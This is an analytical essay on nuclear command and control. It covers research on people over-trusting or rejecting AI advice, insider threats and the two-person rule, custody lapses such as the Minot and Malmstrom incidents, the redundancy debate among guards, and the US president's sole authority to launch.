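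An unpublished undergraduate thesis comes closer to Petrov's situation. In each of five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, its 113 participants had 105 seconds to review 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but what participants believed was an AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. The strike was launched by 31.4% of participants for whom the system had been reliable in the first four crises, 9.1% of those who had already seen it fail once, and 8.8% of those without AI advice.

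These percentages represent only a handful of people in each group, and most participants had no relevant expertise. The thesis also did not test whether people who had seen a failure would later dismiss a correct warning. Still, the result is consistent with the case of Petrov, whose satellite system was new.

### Rejecting good advice

Refusing a machine's help can cause more errors than trusting it too much. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians looking for torn knee ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two per hundred diagnoses, to automation bias. Without the AI, the clinicians would have avoided those mistakes but made about nine more per hundred overall.

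Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%, so whatever made cadets resist bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The counts behind this conclusion look wrong. The paper reports analysing 1,592 rounds and keeping only those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people completing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, would have produced only about 1,580 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, participants who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept their answer would be counted as averse to algorithms.

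A rough correction assumes that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the corrections they needed, and the public about four-fifths. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, cadets would have followed the AI about 10% of the time and the public about 35%. These figures are only indicative, because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not. But they suggest that the cadets made fewer errors of both kinds than the public, which would be a better result for the Army than the paper reports.

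Refusals are also hard to interpret, because people may keep their answers out of distrust of the machine or confidence in themselves. Holbrook's participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at about 66%, compared with about 50% for those who changed them. The machine's wording can also affect trust. In a target-labelling task described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people distrusted an artificial agent most when it offered its label as advice rather than reporting that it had marked the target.

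Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a military example of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation does not support that account, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. The crew failed to consult the system's altitude data, which is a different mistake from overruling a machine's judgment.

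### From the laboratory to the command post

None of these participants risked killing anyone or losing a career. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, or the stress might make them less able to do so. The experiments were also short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may stand watch for weeks with too little sleep. Participants had no superior demanding an answer and no standing order to assume that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault rather than the operator's psychology.

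The machines were unrealistic too. Their advice was wrong half the time in the aircraft task, far more often than an army would tolerate. The advice was scripted or random in all the experiments on identification, killing and nuclear launch, so none measured how people respond to a current AI system that can argue for its recommendation. The errors also weren't chosen to deceive, whereas an adversary would try to corrupt the advice in cases where the false advice looked plausible and the operator had no other source. Error rates from random mistakes probably understate that danger.

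### What reduces over-reliance

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of omission or commission. The co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, just as a second officer in a real crew has other work to do. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference, and ordering students to verify everything produced no significant improvement. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how many events they missed.

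Evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable performed better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar association among students and commercial pilots. This may be only because conscientious people tend both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, however, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did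 not help, while showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

Skitka also tested whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices and was told each time how reliable both sources were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. The bias disappeared when the contrary evidence was as prominent as the machine's advice, which suggests that most people in the simulator hadn't looked at their gauges. Admiral Crowe's proposed change to the large screens on Aegis ships would have made contrary evidence similarly prominent.

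## Insiders and lapses in the custody of nuclear weapons

Armed forces forbid anyone to work alone with a nuclear weapon, even though Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The rule is mainly meant to guard against betrayal, since the people who guard, move and maintain the weapons already have the access that an outsider would have to fight for. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

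Such an act is unlikely on any given day, but Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that it becomes probable over time. If a large organisation faced a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance each day, the chance of at least one such act would be about 31% over ten years and 67% over thirty.

### Locks, partners and screening

The American two-person rule requires two people to be present, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground launch centre of a Minuteman missile, two officers have to act together, and a second centre with its own crew normally has to concur before a launch. The rule is meant to stop a single malicious or deranged insider. It depends on each person watching the other and being willing to object, and on the two not colluding.

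Permissive action links are coded locks that guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons by thieves, rogue officers, or an ally's soldiers. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by only a few Americans. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

The lock works even if the crew is disloyal, but it still depends on the people who set, store and send the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for a similar lock on Minuteman missiles set to all zeros into the 1970s, so that nothing would delay a valid order. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014. Until the late 1990s, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside the boat, because the Navy feared losing contact with a submerged submarine. It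 relied instead on the number of sailors who would have to cooperate in a launch.

The Personnel Reliability Program determines who may work with the weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* describes such programmes as a way of keeping the probability of a nuclear incident as close to zero as possible. An official reviews a candidate's background investigation, medical history and personnel file, and interviews her. After that, she and her doctors, supervisors and colleagues must report anything that might affect her judgment, such as heavy drinking, debt or a family crisis, and the official can suspend her immediately. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme removed several thousand of roughly 100,000 people each year. It relies on warning signs appearing before a person does harm, and on whoever sees them reporting them.

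Bunn and Sagan doubt that screening is reliable. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. Even loyal people may give in to coercion. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together, and in 2004 thieves took £26 million from the bank after seizing both managers' families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him.

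### Minot, August 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its left wing. Nobody on board or at either base knew the warheads were there. The Air Force was removing the warheads from missiles of this type at Minot and flying the missiles south. The bomber should have carried two racks, or pylons, of six inert missiles each.

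The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Minot's munitions staff had replaced one of the two pylons scheduled for movement with another whose components were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected the pylon originally scheduled, which still had its warheads.

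Armed and inert missiles look the same from outside, so four groups had to verify the payload before take-off. *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* (Baker, 2007) describes a fifth check, in a database. The table combines the two accounts.

| Who | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Verify every weapon before any other work | Did not verify them properly |
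| Convoy crew | Verify the payload before towing | Did not inspect the missiles |
| Minot's control centre | Check the pylons' status in a database | Did not check |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not verify it |
| Bomber crew | Check every missile on both pylons | Navigator checked only the right wing |
| Convoy crew at Barksdale | Verify the payload before towing | Found the warheads |

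The missiles had by then sat unnoticed on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. In all, the warheads were missing for over 36 hours before anyone noticed, Senator Carl Levin said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008).

The procedure had deteriorated over years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished to save time. Staff had once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, although it kept that rule for land-based missile warheads. Some airmen did not think that "verify" required a visual check. Inspectors missed all this,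 partly because they might ask a wing to prepare only one aircraft.

The four checks were not independent, because every group believed the missiles were inert and so had the same reason to skip its check. That belief does not fully explain the failure, because the Barksdale crew had no reason to expect warheads either and looked anyway. The difference seems to have been habit. The special protections for nuclear weapons also helped little, because people apply them only to objects they know are nuclear weapons.

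Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the senators that American airmen had always had custody of the weapons, and blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline in a small group at the two bases. The Air Force removed seven leaders and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The Defense Science Board instead described problems that had grown for more than a decade. The Board's account has better evidence, because it also questioned crews who had not been involved and found the same confusion about the rules.

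### Malmstrom, 2014

Launch officers take regular tests of their proficiency with the missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that 34 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were implicated in cheating on these tests. *34 ICBM Launch Officers Implicated in Cheating Probe* (2014) notes that investigators found the cheating during an inquiry into illegal drugs. They eventually examined 100 officers, half of the base's launch force, according to ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* reports that investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of the 100, which left 91.

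Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that the Air Force judged the conduct of 79 officers unacceptable. Of these, 71 had sent or received answers or other information about the test, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the sharing and said nothing. PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014) reports that most of the information passed through four officers whom investigators called "the librarians".

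The pass mark on the proficiency exam was 90%, but officers believed their careers depended on scoring 100%. The investigation's report, quoted in the Observer-Reporter, found that commanders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" the bending of rules. In a U.S. Air Force briefing, Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, mentioned spotty morale and micromanagement at all the missile bases. Incompetence was probably not the main cause of the cheating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers from across the missile force retook the test and 95.6% passed, in line with past averages, though this does not show how the officers who cheated did.

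The investigators found that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known the specific forms it took. The Air Force still dismissed nine commanders, and the head of the wing resigned. Sixteen of the officers received formal punishments short of a court-martial, including loss of pay, and most of the others received milder discipline, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

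The reliability programme depends on colleagues reporting one another, but at Malmstrom many of them were cheating on tests. An officer who reported the cheating would have ended friends' careers over something that commanders seemed to tolerate. The cheating put no missile at risk of launch, and an officer who copies test answers may still refuse an unlawful order.

### The Walker ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union the keys to the Navy's cipher machines from late 1967 until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. The keys let Soviet intelligence read messages that the Navy believed were secure. After Walker retired in 1976, he got the keys from Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was a Navy radio operator. He also recruited his brother and his son.

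Walker's superiors praised his loyalty in their evaluations. Shipmates saw him spend more than a sailor earned, but his business ventures seemed to account for the money. His wife, Barbara, found out about his spying within about a year. She told the FBI only in November 1984, after their divorce, and later said she had kept silent for the sake of their children. The agent who interviewed her noticed that she had been drinking and marked the report for no further action. A supervisor reviewing old files some months later took it seriously. Walker had also tried to recruit their daughter Laura while she was in the Army. She refused but did not report him at the time.

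The people who knew most did not warn the Navy, and the FBI almost discarded the one warning it received. After the arrests, the Navy required two people to handle its most sensitive keys. This rule would probably have hindered Walker and Whitworth, who could often be alone with the keys.

### Doel 4 and the anthrax letters

On 5 August 2014 someone deliberately damaged the steam turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp. The reactor shut down automatically and produced no power until December. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant and no radiation escaped, but estimates of the damage exceeded €100 million. Investigators concluded that the culprit was one of several dozen people with access, but they have not publicly identified anyone.

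No public evidence shows that a colleague noticed anything, so Doel 4 cannot count as a case of ignored warnings. The plant's entry controls narrowed the list of suspects but did not identify who was responsible. The operator afterwards installed more cameras and barred people from entering some areas alone. Such sabotage is less rare than it may seem. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which an American regulator counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most to insiders.

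In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died. The US government concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. Prosecutors relied on a genetic link between the spores and a flask he was responsible for, the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night, and the misleading answers he gave investigators. Bunn and Sagan accept the government's conclusion, and think he wanted to renew interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, rather than to kill.

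The evidence leaves room for doubt. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in that flask but could not prove it. The Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI's methods in 2014. More than a hundred people had access to the flask or samples from it, and investigators found no spores in Ivins's home or car. Some colleagues did not believe he could have prepared the powder unobserved. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a $5.8 million settlement.

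The evidence that screening failed is stronger than the evidence of his guilt. A panel of mainly psychiatric experts read his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman, and had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague. People at the laboratory liked him and considered him eccentric. The Army could have asked for the records but did not follow up. The panel had the benefit of hindsight and supported the government's case, but the Army had missed these facts whether or not he sent the letters.

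### Why colleagues' warnings go nowhere

Bunn and Sagan's guide describes ten mistakes, drawn from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. Several concern warnings. The guide cites a study of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computers, in which 97% had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand and 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion. The study covered only people who went on to commit sabotage, so these percentages do not show that a colleague's worry is a good predictor of it. Many employees behave oddly after a demotion and never harm anyone, which helps to explain why supervisors learn to let such behaviour pass.

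Supervisors may also have reasons to keep quiet. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had defended suicide bombers in front of his peers and superiors for years. But removing an officer took a lot of paperwork, the Army wanted to keep psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. His formal evaluations were all positive. An official on a counterterrorism task force who saw Hasan's emails to an extremist cleric read those evaluations and concluded that the emails were research. Two of the task force's offices each thought the other was monitoring Hasan's messages.

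Managers find it particularly hard to suspect people they have chosen themselves. In 1984, after the Indian army had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because moving them would have undermined her claim to be secular, and two of the bodyguards murdered her that October. A pair of conspirators can also defeat a two-person rule. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, conspiracies made up about a tenth of cases, and guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat.

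People also stop following rules that conflict with convenience or money. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached the wall of a weapons-grade uranium store at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. A new detection system there was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Years earlier, the plant's security contractor had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for repelling mock attacks, after its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target.

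Bunn and Sagan recommend using several layers of protection, rewarding employees who find weaknesses, providing complaint channels that work, removing pointless rules, and preparing for prevention to fail. They want the staff who know the security system best to be monitored most closely, because Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, could search the bureau's own database to see whether it was investigating him. This advice is sensible, but the guide describes failures without comparing them with cases where organisations made the same mistakes and suffered no harm, so it cannot show how much any one remedy reduces the risk.

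### Whether more guards help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

Adding people may add a common cause of failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance through fire. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in 100, an invented rate, and that the aircraft can fly on any one of them. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. In the earlier formula for repeated checks, a shared cause kept the risk from falling below a certain level. Here the risk starts to rise again because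 each added engine can itself cause a disaster. An added guard can too, if she is a traitor. If one guard in 1,000 is a traitor, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance.

People, unlike engines, may also do less because they expect others to do the work. Minot looks like an example because four groups in a row were responsible for the same check, although the Defense Science Board did not establish that any group was relying on the next.

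Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Sagan applies this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers feared that cold would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster, and managers who had first favoured delaying the launch changed their minds when someone reminded them of the backup seal, which the cold also affected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more weight on how NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal results as normal. The managers' later statements support Sagan, but they do not show that NASA would have waited if there had been only one seal.

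Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data exist on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e*, and one guard's success is enough, the force's effectiveness is 1 − (1−*e*)ⁿ.

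| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that everyone stops working. Larger forces have advantages too. One traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five, guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a small force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule.

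Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer in *How a System Backfires*. Common-cause failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but compensating risk-taking did not produce the effect. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about real guards. Sagan has shown that adding guards can backfire, but not how often it does. Bunn suggested measuring the effects in mock attacks, which would work only if the guards did not know the plan in advance, as guards at Y-12 had.

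### The record of two-person control

There has been no known unauthorised nuclear detonation since armed forces adopted two-person control. This is compatible with Sagan's argument, because even in his example of shirking, a second guard raises effectiveness from 75% to 84%, and effectiveness starts to fall only with the third. The two-person rule is also stronger than an extra guard, because neither person can complete the act alone. A traitor can exploit a partner's inattention only if he can get round the second step or persuade the partner to carry it out without thinking.

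The record is weaker evidence of how well the rule works. Locks, screening and the rarity of people who would want to set off a nuclear weapon have all contributed to that record, and nobody can separate their effects. Sixty years without a detonation would also be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of almost 5%. A detonation would require many safeguards to fail in succession, and at Minot several failed on one morning even though nobody was trying to defeat them.

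Sagan writes in *The Limits of Safety*, as quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the armed forces performed during the Cold War "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", though with less success than the public believed. In CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, he calls programmes against insider threats effective but imperfect, and worries that their relative success breeds complacency.

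Current figures on how many people the reliability programme removes, why, and how late would be more informative than the absence of a detonation. No official findings from 2025 or 2026 on nuclear personnel reliability appear to be public. The closest report is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), but it concerns control of the forces after a nuclear attack rather than the people who handle the weapons. The office has classified the whole report and released no redacted version.

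## The leader with sole authority to launch

The two-person rule applies to everyone who handles an American nuclear weapon except the president, who can order its use alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may seek advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule the order.

Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, American commanders planned to use a third atomic bomb on 19 August. President Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty*. The formal policy of 1948, quoted in the Royal Gazette, left the decision to the president "when he considers such a decision to be required". This arrangement, assertive control in Feaver's terms, guards against a rogue officer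 but not against a rogue or confused president.

### How the order travels

If the warning system reports an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. They describe the attack, say how sure they are of it, and explain his options. A military aide who stays close to him carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, he can also ask Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, for a different plan.

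To order a launch, the president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, called the "biscuit". Officers then send the crews an encrypted message. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Says He's the Most Powerful Man Ever*, the message contains the chosen option, the timing, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The article gives 5 to 15 minutes as the time needed to carry out a full launch order. The president can also order a first strike, without any warning of an incoming attack.

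The codes establish that the president gave the order and that the message came from the proper headquarters, but not whether he is sober, well informed or right. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* repeats reports that Bill Clinton lost his codes for months and a rumour that Jimmy Carter sent his to the dry cleaners. A president who has lost the card carrying his codes may be unable to prove his identity, which could delay a valid order and so threatens the "always" half of the requirement.

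A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take about 15. Before the president can decide how to respond, officers have to detect and assess the attack and convene the conference. The president also has to leave enough time to send and carry out an order. If these steps took 8, 4 and 8 minutes, for example, the president would have 10 minutes to decide if the missiles came from Russia. There would be no time to decide if they came from a nearby submarine, because the steps would take longer than the flight. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would actually have less than 10 minutes.

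This deadline matters only if he wants to fire before the attack destroys his land-based missiles or cuts his communications. Bombers can take off early and submarines at sea would probably survive, so he could also wait. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." But Shanahan points out that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. The president has the same sole authority in those cases.

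### What officers may refuse

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that officers must refuse an illegal order. Betts and Waxman (2018) describe his testimony as an attempt to calm senators who feared that President Trump might start a nuclear war on a whim. An order is illegal if it breaks the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at military targets. Kehler has written that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

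When a senator asked Kehler what would happen if he raised a legal objection and the president insisted, Kehler said he did not know. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, said a president could replace the commander or the defence secretary. Something similar happened outside the armed forces in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. In a single evening, the attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the third man in line complied.

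An officer also has little basis for refusing a launch order. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and anyone who disobeys does so at her own risk. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared plans, so an order to use one is harder to call plainly criminal. She cannot legally refuse an order merely because it is foolish. A missile crew knows even less than the generals, because the message it receives specifies what to launch but not why.

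CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that a president can use nuclear weapons however he likes. The law does limit him, but in practice the limit depends on a senior officer who recognises an illegal order, says so within minutes, and is not replaced by someone more willing.

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and in 1975 a board of officers recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who later made the case widely known, the Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was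 lawful, and Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being.

The Air Force had a reason for its position, since two officers underground cannot assess a president's state of mind, and a valid order might fail if every crew held its own inquiry. But Hering was asking what safeguard existed above him, not refusing to launch, and the Air Force could have described one without asking crews to operate it. Other trainees could also see from its response that asking such a question might harm their careers.

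### Schlesinger's instruction and Milley's meeting

In August 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any nuclear order from the White House. *The President's Weapon*, an Atlantic article reprinted by Reader Supported News, describes Nixon in this period as sinking into "an angry paranoia" while he alone held authority over the weapons.

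The evidence for the instruction is weak. Newspapers reported within weeks of the resignation that Schlesinger had watched for irregular orders to the armed forces, but that is a less specific claim. The claim about nuclear orders rests mainly on his own later statements, and he had some interest in being remembered as the man who kept the country safe. No written instruction appears to have surfaced. If he did give the instruction, it had no clear legal force against a direct order from the president, and nobody knows whether commanders would have obeyed Schlesinger.

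The events of January 2021 are much better documented. Two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask how to prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then gathered the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre. He went over the launch procedure, told them he was part of it, and had each confirm that they understood.

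Milley explained his actions in a memorandum to Congress that September, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. He wrote that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, Milley would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". On this account, he was reminding officers of existing rules.

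Critics thought that he had gone further. Senator Marco Rubio called for his dismissal, and Alexander Vindman, a retired Army officer who had testified against Trump, said that if the reports were true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. Whether he had done so depends on what the officers were supposed to do if an order arrived while Milley was absent or objecting. He had added only a chance to advise if they would still have passed the order on. But if they would have held it, an unelected general had given himself a veto over the commander-in-chief, and a less scrupulous general could do the same to a president who was perfectly well. Schlesinger was at least a civilian whom the Senate had confirmed to run the department. No actual order tested either man's arrangement.

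### August 1991: a leader without his briefcase

On 18 August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed President Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its telephone lines. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, were in a building nearby and also lost their link to Moscow. They returned to Moscow with the briefcase the next day. Gorbachev could not approve or forbid a launch for about three days, until the coup collapsed.

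The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was among the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had a third. The Cheget sent permission to the General Staff, whose officers would then issue the launch orders. Accounts differ on whether they could have issued them without the president's permission, and some Western analysts have argued that they physically could. According to some later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy agreed among themselves to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters.

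No evidence suggests that the plotters wanted to use nuclear weapons, so the episode was only a weak test of the "never" requirement. But the Soviet arrangement gave three people a briefcase each without clearly ensuring that a launch needed the political leader's consent. In a coup, the spare briefcases helped whoever held them. If the accounts of the three commanders are right, the remaining safeguard was their willingness to disobey, which did not come from any procedure.

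### Playing the president

No president has had to decide under a nuclear warning, so no one can observe how a president would do it. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, to see what other people do in that position. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted them, reports that they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021.

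*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear attack. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads the participant to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. Advisers report incoming missiles and offer three ways to retaliate before the attack destroys the American land-based missiles. The simulation stops when an aide displays the launch codes, so participants never learn whether the attack was real.

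Most participants chose to retaliate, but published figures differ. Kütt said in an ISPR news article, *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. Riles, introducing an interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, says that two-thirds of participants launch, even when warned that the alarm may be false. The remaining third would be more than "very few", so the two statements may refer to different groups. Riles also gives the time for the decision as seven or eight minutes, perhaps because the briefing takes up the rest of the available time.

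*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the sessions and of interviews held afterwards. No journal article with the number of participants and full results appears to have come out by early December 2026, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either figure. The participants were not presidents, and their choices could not kill anyone. Players may also expect a game about a nuclear attack to include one, whereas the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 had good reason to expect a fault. Weiner and Kütt conclude that a president may not decide as rationally as American policy assumes. Their evidence gives reason to doubt that assumption, but a decision to retaliate is not in itself irrational.

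The list of options may have influenced the result. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment by Weiner in which some people saw only nuclear options and others also saw the words "don't launch". More people declined to launch when the list included that choice. The extra refusals came partly from people who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. A president can always refuse to launch, but these people seem not to have thought of refusing when it wasn't listed. Weiner wants every briefing to present the choice not to launch as prominently as the others.

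Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and their colleagues found a related effect in a study that was still under review in August 2025. They asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. When people could choose between no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing two million, more of them chose the smaller strike than when it was the only nuclear option, because the larger strike made it look moderate. Whoever draws up the president's list of options therefore has some influence over his decision without any formal authority.

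### The case for a second signature

Kos reports that presidents have usually consulted advisers about nuclear weapons but have not always taken their advice. Reformers want to make consultation compulsory, or to require someone's consent. Betts and Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that any order to use nuclear weapons first is authentic, and the attorney general to certify that it is lawful. The main argument for reform is that one person can be drunk, ill, enraged or misinformed, and that every other step in handling these weapons takes this into account. Post, who once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, told the nuclear-risk non-profit NTI that sole authority brings little benefit when a decision is not urgent.

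According to a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank, opponents worry that requiring a second official to approve a launch would slow the response to an imminent attack. It might also weaken deterrence, since an enemy could hope that the two officials would disagree or that one would be unreachable. Allies who rely on American protection might worry about the same failures.

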